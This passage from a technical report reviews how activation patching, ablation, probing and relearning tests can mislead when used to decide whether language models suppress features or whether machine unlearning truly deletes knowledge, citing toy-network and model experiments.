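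To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran a second prompt that ended in a word with a different rhyme, such as "fear". They copied its activations into the original run and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear" instead of "fright". When they replaced the activations at the line break in every layer, Qwen3-32B switched rhymes in 1 per cent of its completions and Llama-3.1-70B in 2 per cent. When they replaced those at the last word of the first line instead, the rates were 76 and 75 per cent. The information at the line break was therefore an unread feature in these two models, at least for the choice of rhyme.

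In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, changing the activation at the line break in a single layer switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of completions. Ma and Rui used path patching to find how information about the rhyme reached the line break. First they changed only the last word's activation and recorded the resulting outputs of certain attention heads at the line break. Then they inserted only those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. Inserting the outputs of five heads switched the rhyme in 57 per cent of completions, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the line break.

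The controls had almost no effect. Patching randomly chosen sets of heads, or heads from a comparison group, did not produce the new rhyme. Real patches at the last word changed the rhyme in up to 96 per cent of completions in Gemma-3-27B and 90 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Replacing the same activation with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme, so damage to the activation can't explain the result. But the main tests used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

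### What a positive result supports

Ma and Rui caution that their result might not apply to ordinary writing, because the activation at the line break might affect the rhyme only when a researcher inserts an artificial activation there. Denoising and noising both test runs that didn't happen naturally, so the evidence is stronger when several tests agree. To make a case for suppression, researchers need to show that the component responds to the feature, that removing this response brings back the feature or its effect, and that the output changes, with no similar change in the controls.

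When all of these are present, they support a causal claim about one site, one set of inputs and one metric. Such a claim could be that, on a given set of restaurant reviews, one head responds to hostility by lowering the logit of "bad" relative to "good" by 2. The same head might do something else on news articles. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the choice of dataset as part of the behaviour they are explaining, because an explanation that is accurate on one dataset often fails on another.

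A positive result does not show that the site is the only one that matters. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) note in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* that changing other parts of a model may work just as well, so an effective intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about location. A negative result is also limited, since another component may compensate for the change or the inserted activation may not fit its new context.

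Patching also can't show why training produced a mechanism, because it works on a network whose weights are already fixed. McDougall and colleagues worked out the effects of L10H7 in detail, but it's still unclear why training produced it.

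## When does activation patching give the wrong answer?

Activation patching can falsely indicate suppression or miss real suppression. This usually happens because the researcher replaced too little or too much of the state, or created a mixture that the network would never produce itself.

### A direction that the network doesn't normally use

The restoration test changes a state along a single direction, which researchers often find by training. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed even when the network doesn't normally use that direction to carry the feature. They call this an interpretability illusion.

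A patch along a direction changes the output only if the two runs differ along it and later layers respond to it. A trained direction can get these two properties from different places. One part is disconnected, which means that it varies with the feature but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, which means that it could affect the output but normally stays the same:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

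Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The second number is normally 0, so only the third carries x to the output. Suppose x is 1, and a researcher patches along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run in which x is 5. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output rises from 1 to 5. This matches the other run's output, even though the third number hasn't changed.

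They found a similar case in GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary task. DAS produced a direction that seemed to encode which of the two names came first. The direction lay in the neurons of an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching along it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the whole layer increased the difference by 8 per cent. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) discusses this case among other learned patches that have a larger effect than patching the whole state.

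The illusion biases a study towards finding suppression. If a researcher trains a direction at a late layer to restore the answer that a faded feature supported, the patch may work through a dormant route. The feature's loss then appears to have changed the answer, although the network might never have used the feature at that layer.

### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion", partly because the test for it can reject a sound direction. Makelov and colleagues compare a patch along the full direction with a patch along only the part that the next layer of weights can read, and they suspect an illusion if the effect shrinks a lot. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the copying network and the direction (0, 0, 1), which does carry x. Patching with the readable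 part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), kept only 20 per cent of the effect, so the direction failed the test.

That figure depends on scaling, because the readable part is shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, gives the patch its full effect. The same is true of the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The test flags both directions without rescaling and neither with it, so it doesn't distinguish them in this network.

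Wu and colleagues also point out that activations normally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a disconnected part is not a fault in itself. Their third objection is that the MLP direction rarely changed GPT-2's answer. The patched model gave the predicted name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, while the unpatched model got 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The low rate is a good reason to report how often the answer changes, since the logit difference alone suggests a large effect.

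The two groups also disagree about what a successful patch reveals. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer can equivalently be described as containing two directions that carry the feature and normally cancel each other. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases of this kind as evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues' analysis predicts such a pair in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature, and they think it implausible that networks contain so many.

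A researcher can divide one vector into two opposing parts in many ways. Such a pair could easily be mistaken for a feature and its suppressor, but none of these divisions shows that a component detected the feature and responded to it.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, where they think the illusion is less likely. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. As another precaution, it looks for groups of directions that share little information with one another, rather than choosing directions for their effect on the output.

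Patching the residual stream can still give the wrong answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained there with DAS often changed the output more than replacing the entire state at the same site. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on movie reviews that it completes with "great" or "terrible". Just before the output, patching one trained direction moved the answer three times as far as switching the whole review.

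Patching one direction can change the output more than replacing the whole state. Suppose the output is the first number of a two-number state, and two runs differ by (7, 24). Replacing the whole state changes the output by 7. The direction (0.8, 0.6) captures (16, 12) of the difference, so patching along it changes the output by 16. The remainder, (−9, 12), would change the output by −9. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the total only if the remainder changes the output in the opposite direction.

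The rest pushes the output back here only because of the direction the researcher chose, and no component has responded to anything. In a study of fading, this effect could be mistaken for suppression.

The training objective explains most of the excess. Standard DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, so it selects directions like (0.8, 0.6). When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing any learned patch with the whole-state patch at the same site. By that comparison, a recovery score of 3 from a trained direction is a warning sign, particularly where the whole-state patch has no effect.

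### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablation tends to err in the opposite direction. When components back each other up, ablating one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no part or only removes a feature the network has already used.

Self-repair can produce the same result. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, later layers changed their outputs and partly compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. The ablation score then measures the damage left after the repair.

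Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that patching and ablation can disagree even without any repair. Take two inputs, A and B, that lead to different internal states. Component i writes an amount αᵢ along a fixed direction, and each unit it writes changes the model's score by βᵢ. The sign of the score determines the answer. In the run on B, the two interventions change the score by these amounts:

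patching in the component's output from A: βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))

ablating the component: −βᵢαᵢ(B)

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its output differs between the inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on how large its output is on B. Either quantity can be large while the other is small, so a large effect from one method doesn't imply a large effect from the other.

Suppose three components each write 1 on A and −0.5 on B, every βᵢ is 1, and the rest of the network adds 0.5. The score is 3.5 on A and −1 on B. Patching any one component from A into B raises B's score to 0.5 and changes the answer. Ablating any one raises it only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Ablating all three raises it to 0.5 and changes the answer. Conversely, a component that writes 4 on both inputs has no patching effect but a large ablation effect.

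Khemais tested the theory on small transformers that looked up a value for a given key. A marker indicated whether the next token was the key or a stand-in that the network first had to translate. In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP gave a median recovery score of 1.043 and changed the answer in 85 per cent of cases. Yet when Khemais ablated the weights feeding that output, the network still answered 57 per cent of the affected inputs correctly.

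A successful patch shows that a component can change the answer, but the answer may not normally depend on that component alone. If ablating the component has little effect, a researcher can repeat the ablation with all later components frozen at their original outputs. A much larger effect means that later components were compensating. If the effect stays small, several components may be performing the same function, and the researcher can test this by ablating them together.

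### Removing a direction without removing the feature

An ablation can also fail because the feature is still present afterward. *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models* (Jiang, 2026) studied Mamba, a type of network that carries a running state from token to token and doesn't use attention. Jiang fine-tuned a 24-layer Mamba model on parity, which means saying whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and separately on counting how deeply brackets are nested.

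Patching the whole state at the second-to-last layer recovered 97.5 per cent of the difference in the right answer's logit on parity and 98.4 per cent on brackets. But removing the direction that a linear probe used to read the answer did not break the task, and neither did removing up to 32 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

In a revised version of the paper, Jiang concludes that the removals don't show whether the model needed the feature, because they hadn't erased it. The state has 768 dimensions and stores the feature redundantly, so a new probe can still read it after one direction is removed. The model may therefore have needed the feature, even though these results seem to show that it didn't use what the probe detected.

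Jiang then used a more thorough procedure, training a probe, removing its direction, and repeating with a new probe on what remained. On parity, removing about 255 directions this way reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 89 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by 1.3 per cent. A new probe still scored 63.5 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing, so even this removal was incomplete.

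The same procedure can identify a feature that a layer doesn't need in linear form. In one run of a smaller Mamba model, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy on parity to near chance without harming the model's answers. The model may still have held the information in a form that no linear probe could read.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports another case in which a model seems not to use a feature that probes can decode. The feature was a measure of distance, decoded from the model's state. Removing the directions the probes used did less damage than removing the same number of random directions, even when 32 of the state's 64 dimensions were removed. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, provided that a new probe can't decode the distance after the removal.

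Choosing the wrong direction usually makes a study less likely to find suppression. If a researcher restores a feature along a direction that captures only a fraction of it, the output may not change, and the network will appear not to use the feature. Jiang's remedy for ablation is to train a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting the result. For restoration, patching the whole state can show whether the site carries anything relevant that the chosen direction misses.

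### Patching too late

Jiang's recovery scores of 97.5 and 98.4 per cent are less impressive than they look, because only one block follows the patched layer. A patch that late can transfer a nearly finished answer, however the network produced it. Patching the last layer necessarily recovered exactly 100 per cent, because nothing after it mixes in information from other positions.

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) tried to separate an intermediate variable from the answer. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, read a passage and a table that assigned a symbol to each of four languages, and had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri replaced the state at the last tokens of the prompt with the state from a donor run, which had a different passage and table. If the patch transferred only the language, the model should look up the donor passage's language in the original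 prompt's table and give a symbol that appeared nowhere in the donor's prompt.

Patches at layers 36 to 42 made the model choose the predicted symbol more often than the other wrong ones. The model's accuracy on the original question fell from its normal 92 per cent to 81 per cent with patches at layer 36, 53 per cent at layer 42 and 19 per cent at layer 48. Even at layer 48, the predicted symbol remained more common than the other wrong ones. Mazaheri concludes that patches this deep replace the late computation entirely, so they transfer the donor's nearly finished answer instead of the language.

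That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. If the patch carried over the donor's finished answer, the model should favour the donor's own symbol, not the predicted one. Accuracy would also fall if the patch transferred the language, because the model would then give a different answer. Counting how often the model gives the donor's own symbol would help.

Patching a late layer can appear to undo suppression even when none occurred. Suppose a model represents "Paris" at layer 20 but answers "Rome". A researcher replaces the model's layer 45 state with one from a run that answers "Paris", and the model now says "Paris". This doesn't show that the model had suppressed "Paris" between layers 20 and 45, because the inserted state already favoured "Paris". The patch would have had the same effect if the original run had merely strengthened "Rome", or had never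 represented "Paris" at all.

To avoid this, a researcher should patch immediately after the suspected component and change only the feature, not the whole state. They should also choose a donor for which the feature and the finished answer predict different outputs, as in Mazaheri's design. Mazaheri also recommends reporting task accuracy alongside the rate of predicted answers.

Patching too early can make a feature seem suppressed when it may not be. When Mazaheri inserted the donor's language at layer 33, no trace of it remained at a fixed set of later layers. About half of the effect remained there after patching at layer 36, and nearly all of it after patching at layer 39. Mazaheri thinks a more likely explanation than suppression is that later layers attended to the original passage and recomputed its language, but overwriting or a mismatch with the surrounding activations could also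 explain the loss. Blocking access to the passage after the patch would help distinguish these explanations, but Mazaheri did not run that test.

The results also depend on the choice of donor and baseline. In a second task, tracking objects as they swapped places, between 15 and 23 of 42 components had significant effects, depending on how Mazaheri paired the inputs. Only 14 had significant effects in all four pairings. The baseline matters because a patch that merely disrupts a choice among four answers will still lead the model to pick the predicted one about a quarter of the time. Mazaheri therefore compared how often the model picked the predicted answer with the average rate for the other wrong answers. An earlier comparison with the unpatched run had produced six false positives.

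### Patches that work only together

Most patching studies change one site at a time, which can miss effects that depend on several sites at once. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-2 models store instructions such as "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly". They took the residual stream state at the instruction's last token, which they call an instruction vector, and inserted it into a run that had a filler token in place of the instruction.

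Inserting the vectors from two layers together often improved the right answer's rank by more than the sum of the improvements from inserting each alone. For the question about flying, layers 3 and 7 worked well together, as did layers 3 and 4, but each of these layers did much less alone. Yet a linear probe could identify the task from the vectors with over 98 per cent accuracy. A feature can therefore be easy to read with a linear method even when its effects on the output don't add up linearly.

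The size of this interaction is uncertain. The statistical test used the ten best-performing combinations for each task, which favours large joint effects. The main measure was the reciprocal of the answer's rank, which rises ten times as much when the answer moves from rank 10 to rank 1 as when it moves from 100 to 10. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the same pattern in the logits, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the interaction.

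Such interactions can hide suppression, because restoring a feature at one site may have little effect when later layers depend on it at two. The remedy is to patch plausible pairs of sites as well as single sites, and to compare each pair's joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects.

Testing one component alone can mislead, because its interaction with another component can even reverse its apparent role. In one of Khemais's networks, ablating a single head made the network treat 93 per cent of ordinary keys as stand-ins. When Khemais also ablated the MLP in the same layer, the network instead read 97.7 per cent of stand-ins literally and handled ordinary keys almost perfectly.

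### States the network would never produce

In the copying network, the second number is always 0 unless the patch sets it to 2, and the output changes only because of that otherwise impossible value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from a network's normal states into harmless ones and pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways and so produce behaviour the network wouldn't otherwise show.

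Restoration is especially prone to this problem. In the two-dimensional example of dilution, restoring the feature's share to 0.80 meant raising its projection from 4 to 16, a value it had never had. A real model might change its answer after such a patch because the value was extreme, not because a lost feature had returned, and this would bias the verdict towards suppression.

Unnatural states can also hide a real effect. Mazaheri replaced all fourteen attention and MLP outputs from layer 36 to layer 42 at once. This raised the rate of the predicted symbol by only 2.5 percentage points over the baseline, while replacing the residual stream at layer 42 raised it by 42.5. The fourteen outputs, each computed in the donor run, may not have fit with the rest of the state.

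A researcher can check whether the patched state is unusual by comparing it with states from ordinary inputs, for example in its length and its projection on the feature's direction. Restoring the feature in small steps also helps. The result is easier to trust if the output changes steadily while the feature stays within its normal range than if the output changes only at a strength the network never reaches.

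## What do the tests show when the feature is known in advance?

In most trained networks, researchers have to work out which direction carries a feature, and a wrong choice can make a test misleading. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) avoided this problem by building small networks in which they knew every feature and how it entered the hidden state. They trained the networks to stop outputting one feature and tested whether a small change could bring it back.

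### Sixteen features in four numbers

Each network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input x is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature. Each feature is present in 10 per cent of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise 0. An encoder E turns the 16 numbers into a hidden state h of only four, and a decoder U turns those four back into 16 outputs:

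h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

The list b holds one bias for each output, a constant that the network adds whatever the input.

Four dimensions have room for only four directions at right angles, so the 16 features have to overlap. In the main experiments, Samanta and colleagues gave two features, A and B, encoder vectors of length 0.2 that pointed in exactly opposite directions. Together the two features contribute

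e_B(x_B − x_A)

to the hidden state, where e_B is B's encoder vector. The state therefore records only the difference between their strengths, as in the two-feature code h = f₁ − f₂, so no decoder can get B right every time. Ablating B's direction also removes A. In 30 of these networks, it more than doubled the average squared error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046.

This arrangement can arise without anyone imposing it. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 networks with free encoders. A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5 per cent of the networks where the two features occurred independently, and in 48 per cent of those where they never occurred together.

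Once a network could reconstruct its inputs, the researchers continued training with a penalty on B's output:

loss = average squared error over the 16 outputs + x̂_B²

If the encoder stays fixed and the network already reconstructs B as well as it can, the best output for B would be one-seventeenth of its former strength. Inputs with B would still stand out as clearly as before. Training instead pushed B's output to zero on almost every input. A ReLU unit that is well below its threshold on every input gets no gradient, so training can easily leave it there.

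Samanta and colleagues call this suppression, but it is an effect of training rather than a response within one forward pass. The bias that silences B has the same value whether or not B is present, so a replacement test would swap it for an identical value and change nothing. In this report's terms, B is closer to an unread feature.

### Restoring one bias

Because the encoder was fixed, the hidden state had to keep B. To test whether the output could still pick B out, the researchers reset only B's bias to its value from before the penalty.

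The detection score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with B gets a higher B output than a randomly chosen input without it, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every input with B gets a lower output than every input without it. Across 100 networks, restoring the bias raised the average score from 0.505 to 0.815.

The recovery was only partial. From the restored output, the researchers detected B in 35.5 per cent of the inputs containing it, using a threshold chosen on separate inputs to allow about 1 per cent false positives. When B was present, the average squared error in its reported strength fell from 0.397 to 0.223, which is still large for strengths between 0.2 and 1. Detection was best when they compared inputs containing only B with inputs containing only A (0.946), and worse when other features were also present (0.840).

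The bias works because of how B affects its own score, the number that goes into the ReLU. For an input that contains only B, at strength m, the score is

z = qm + b_B

where q is the amount that one unit of B adds. In all 100 networks q was still positive after training with the penalty, so B still raised its own score, but the lowered bias kept the score below zero. Raising the bias adds the same amount to every score. It can therefore reveal differences that the ReLU had flattened to zero, but it can't change which inputs score highest.

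In another 30 networks, restoring the bias alone gave an AUROC of 0.820, and restoring B's decoder weights alone gave 0.557. Restoring both gave exactly the original value, 0.853, because the encoder hadn't changed.

### An output that rises for the wrong inputs

Samanta and colleagues also tried a patch that replaced ReLU(z) with the absolute value of z, which could help if the ReLU is zeroing a useful negative value. The patch made B's output much larger, but AUROC fell to 0.159, so an input without B usually got a higher B output than an input with it.

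The patch fails because it discards the sign. B raises a score that starts out negative and so brings it closer to zero, while A pushes it further away. Suppose q is 0.5, the lowered bias is −0.8, the original bias was −0.1, and each feature has strength 0.8 when present:

| Input | Score z | Output with ReLU | Output with absolute value | Output with bias restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
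| A only | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The absolute value gives the lowest output to the only input that contains B. In all 100 networks, it ranked every input with only A above every input with only B. It produced an average B output of 0.77 even when the input was empty.

The failure showed up only on inputs without B. On inputs containing B, the output rose from zero and the average error fell from 0.397 to 0.229, almost as far as with the restored bias. A researcher who tested only those inputs would have concluded that the feature had returned.

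### When the encoder can change

Bias restoration stopped working when the encoder could learn during the penalty phase. With the encoder and decoder learning at the same rate, B's encoder vector shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

Repairing the first layer is not enough if a later one can change. In networks with an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias gave only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before the penalty. In networks that used GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, the typical size of B's output fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, but AUROC stayed at 0.85, so the output still separated inputs with B from inputs without it about as well as before.

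The encoder might have shrunk B because of the penalty on B's output or because of the losses on the other 15. To separate these causes, Samanta and colleagues took 30 networks that had gone through the penalty phase with a fixed encoder, let the encoder learn, and trained three copies of each:

| Further training | Length of B's encoder vector | Linear probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
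| Other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| Other 15 outputs, with B always set to 0 | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
| B's output only, with the penalty | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training only the other outputs shrank B's vector almost to zero, even though the loss did not include B's output. The same training left the vector unchanged when B never appeared in the inputs. The vector therefore shrank because of B's effect on the other outputs.

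This is compression, because the encoder passes on less of B and no component detects B and opposes it. The loss on B's output normally trains the network to keep the feature. In a control without the penalty, where all 16 outputs had their ordinary loss, a linear probe scored 0.784 after training in which the encoder's weights could change.

The probe's score fell to 0.702 in the third row even though B's vector hadn't changed. The encoder vectors of the other features had moved, which changed the background against which the probe had to detect B.

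### Why interference has a cost

Samanta and colleagues explain the shrinking with a theorem. Let r be the 15 other features, and let ξ be the difference between B's strength and its average. The theorem assumes that the network's predictions of r have the form

r̂ = f₀(r) + C(r)vξ

Here v is B's encoder vector, f₀(r) is the prediction when B is at its average, and C(r) describes how a shift in the hidden state changes the prediction. If ξ is independent of r and has variance σ², the average loss on the other features is

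L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where H is the average of C(r)ᵀC(r) and n is 16, the number of outputs.

B adds error to the other predictions in proportion to the square of its effect on them, so halving v cuts the added error to a quarter. The expanded squared error contains the original squared error, the squared interference from B, and a cross term proportional to the product of the original error and the interference. Because B is independent of the other features, the cross term averages to zero, so the added error is just the squared interference. Gradient descent in very small steps then shrinks every part of v that affects the other predictions and leaves the rest unchanged.

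The result holds only if f₀ and C stay fixed while v changes, and if neither depends on ξ. With ReLU outputs, this means B must not change which other outputs are above zero. In the experiment, all the weights changed together, so the theorem explains the pressure on B but not the exact course of training.

Independence matters most for applying the idea elsewhere. If B tended to occur with another feature, part of B's contribution would help predict that feature, and training could keep that part. Features of language often occur together, so the pressure may be weaker in language models.

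The benefit of removing B was also small. Error on the other features fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152 when B was in the training inputs, and to 0.0162 when B was absent and its vector stayed at full length. Most of the improvement therefore came from other changes to the encoder.

### What remains of the feature

A more flexible probe could still detect B, although a linear probe at chance suggests that it was gone. Samanta and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on the hidden states, and their AUROC fell from 0.931 before the penalty phase to 0.718 after the other outputs had shrunk B's vector.

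Most of this score may come from the roughly 21 per cent of inputs that contain none of the other 15 features. For these inputs, the hidden state is exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it. A probe that detected only this difference and guessed on all other inputs would score about 0.68.

This signal was too faint to survive noise. When the researchers added random noise to the hidden state, at 10 per cent of the state's typical size before the penalty, the trees' score fell to 0.506. Before the penalty phase, the same noise had hardly affected the trees, which scored 0.915. B was therefore strictly still present, but a later layer could use it only if its input were almost free of noise.

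The paper recommends three checks for anyone who claims that a feature was hidden or recovered:

- Test inputs that lack the feature as well as inputs that contain it.
- Measure the size of the output separately from how well it distinguishes the two kinds of input, and from how accurately it reports the feature's strength.
- State which parts of the network could change during training.

One of the paper's own results fails the first check. In a small transformer, raising the bias of a suppressed token increased its average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. But raising a token's logit raises its probability on any input. Samanta and colleagues don't count this result as recovery because it lacks a comparison with inputs where the token doesn't belong.

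The autoencoders are tiny, their data is artificial, and restoring the bias requires a saved copy of the earlier value. When 30 networks learned their own encoders, restoration worked less well, raising AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that large language models behave the same way.

### Restoring an unlearned class

Researchers who study machine unlearning investigate a similar question in larger models. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. These researchers usually say "suppression" when the information remains in the model but no longer reaches the output, whether or not any component opposes it.

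Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers that had to forget one class, such as birds. They used sparse autoencoders to find features specific to that class. They then ran the same image through the original and the unlearned model and changed each of these features in the unlearned model:

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

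Most of the methods appeared only to hide the class. After training with random labels, for example, one model recognised no birds, but it recognised all of them when patched at any of the three layers tested. With EU-K, a method that resets layers, recognition stayed at 0 per cent throughout.

These results are less conclusive than they look because the patch inserts features that the original model detected in the image. If the unlearned model then outputs "bird", its later layers can still use those features, but its earlier layers may no longer produce them. Similarly, EU-K's score of zero may mean only that the reset layers can't use the inserted features.

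The patch also pushes features past their original values. If a feature has a value of 1 in the unlearned model and 3 in the original, the patch sets it to 21. Even in a model retrained without any bird images, patching raised accuracy on bird images from 0 to over 95 per cent. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features that the model had kept from its earlier, broader training, but a patch this strong might also force the model to answer "bird". They report accuracy after patching only for images of the forgotten class, so the results don't show whether the patched model would also call a lorry a bird.

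Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, patched activations in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original. If the original model's later layers can produce the forgotten answer from the unlearned model's state, that state still contains usable information about the answer.

The original model may also work out the answer from other token positions, so the test needs a baseline. Lee and colleagues first inserted states from a model that had never seen the data and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. They then did the same with the unlearned model's states. The share erased at each layer is

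erased share = (drop with the unlearned model's states) / (drop with the never-trained model's states)

They limited this share to between 0 and 1 and averaged it over the layers where the first drop was large enough to matter, giving more weight to larger drops.

In one case, a model had learned to avoid the answer "historical fiction". At layer 11, patching in the never-trained model's states lowered the log-probability by 0.838, while patching in the unlearned model's states lowered it by 0.088, so about 10 per cent of the knowledge was gone. A similar score based on the logit lens was 100 per cent. Over all the layers, the score was 0.80 with the logit lens and 0.21 with patching. Lee and colleagues conclude that unlearning had changed the form of the representation, which makes this a case of recoding.

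In a test on 60 models, the logit lens distinguished those that had seen the data from those that hadn't with an AUROC of 0.927, and patching reached 0.971. All of these models were small and had learned facts about invented authors, so the method still needs testing on other kinds of knowledge.

### Relearning as a test

Other studies briefly retrain the model after unlearning to see whether the knowledge returns. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used this test on language models with 3 billion parameters that had unlearned facts about celebrities. They retrained each model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. Llama-3.2's accuracy rose from 0 to between 18 and 68 per cent, depending on the unlearning method.

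Each question had three possible answers, and the researchers kept only the questions that the unlearned model had got wrong. A model that guessed again at random would therefore score about 33 per cent. The highest scores are good evidence that knowledge had survived, but guessing could explain the lowest, such as those from retraining Llama-3.2 on unrelated instructions, which reached at most 33 per cent.

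To find the cause inside the models, Yang and colleagues also estimated each neuron's influence on the forgotten answer by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the answer's probability. After unlearning, negative influences had grown more than positive ones had shrunk, which suggests that the models had learned to suppress the answer without losing what supported it. With one unlearning method, the logit lens ranked a random wrong answer above the right one about 80 per cent of the time in some late layers, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

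Of the unlearning results, this is the closest to suppression as defined here, but the evidence comes from gradients, and the researchers did not replace the neurons' outputs to see whether the answer returned. The negative influence also appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which tokens to read, so some of these neurons may prevent the model from retrieving the answer rather than counteract it. When Yang and colleagues penalised new negative influence during unlearning, retraining on a tenth of the facts brought accuracy to only 15 per cent.

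*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested models that received many unlearning requests in a row. After 100 requests under mild settings, Yi-6B's accuracy fell from 78.9 to 16.8 per cent on the material it was meant to forget, and from 65.5 to 14.4 per cent on material it was meant to keep. Brief retraining on the forgotten material restored these to 80.8 and 65.2 per cent. With a learning rate ten times higher, both stayed near zero after retraining, so the model had permanently lost the material it was meant to keep as well as the material it was meant to forget.

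Xu and colleagues found one method that seemed to remove the target permanently while doing less damage elsewhere. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell to 27.8 per cent and recovered only to 31.5 per cent after retraining, while accuracy on the retained material ended at 53.5 per cent. But this retraining used unrelated data, whereas in the main experiments even a tenth of the forgotten material was enough to restore performance. The removal may therefore have seemed permanent because the test was easier.

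The choice of training data can reverse a test's result on the same model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model that had unlearned a secret produced it again after a single training step on the secret. When the model was trained instead on background text from the same domain, the secret's probability was still below 0.3 per cent after 50 steps.

Retraining on the forgotten material can also teach it from scratch, which may be why Yi-6B ended up slightly above its original accuracy. Relearning tests therefore need a control model that never had the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal result, in which such a model doesn't produce the target after training on harmless data.

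Retraining can raise a score by repairing general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that a badly damaged Zephyr-7B model regained some accuracy on the targeted knowledge after retraining, while its general accuracy rose from 26 to 55 per cent. The paper concludes that retraining had partly repaired the model rather than restored the knowledge it was supposed to forget.

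## Do language models compute a right answer and then suppress it?

Many language models give the wrong number when asked how many times a letter occurs in a word, even though probes can read the right number from the models' activations. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that the models compute the count and that a few late components then actively suppress it.

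The experiment covered 12 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half had further training to follow instructions. A typical prompt for a base model was "The number of p's in apple is", so the next token should be the count. Across 10,000 prompts, 1, 2 and 3 were each the right answer equally often. Most models scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" to almost everything, while the Llama base models gave each number about equally often, whatever the word.

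The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each letter and layer and tested it on words it had not seen. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on the individual tokens of a word scored above 90 per cent in the early layers. Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent at the word's last token, where the probe has to give the total for the whole word, but below 80 per cent at the prompt's last token, where the model produces its answer.

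That drop occurs between token positions, so it needs a different explanation from a drop between layers. Some of the information about the count was apparently discarded before it reached the position where the model would have used it, so a late component could not have suppressed it. But Datta and colleagues describe the loss as moderate, so the last position probably still holds more information about the count than the model's answers reflect.

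The probe results also don't show whether the models count at all. If the activations record that "apple" has a "p" in second place and another in third, a linear probe can learn to add these up, and then the probe is counting, not the model. Testing only on unseen words shows that the probe hasn't memorised the answers, but it doesn't rule out that the probe does the counting. A better check would be to train a probe to count p's on prompts that ask about a's. If it did equally well, the activations would hold the word's spelling, not an answer to the question.

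### What the late layers do to the count

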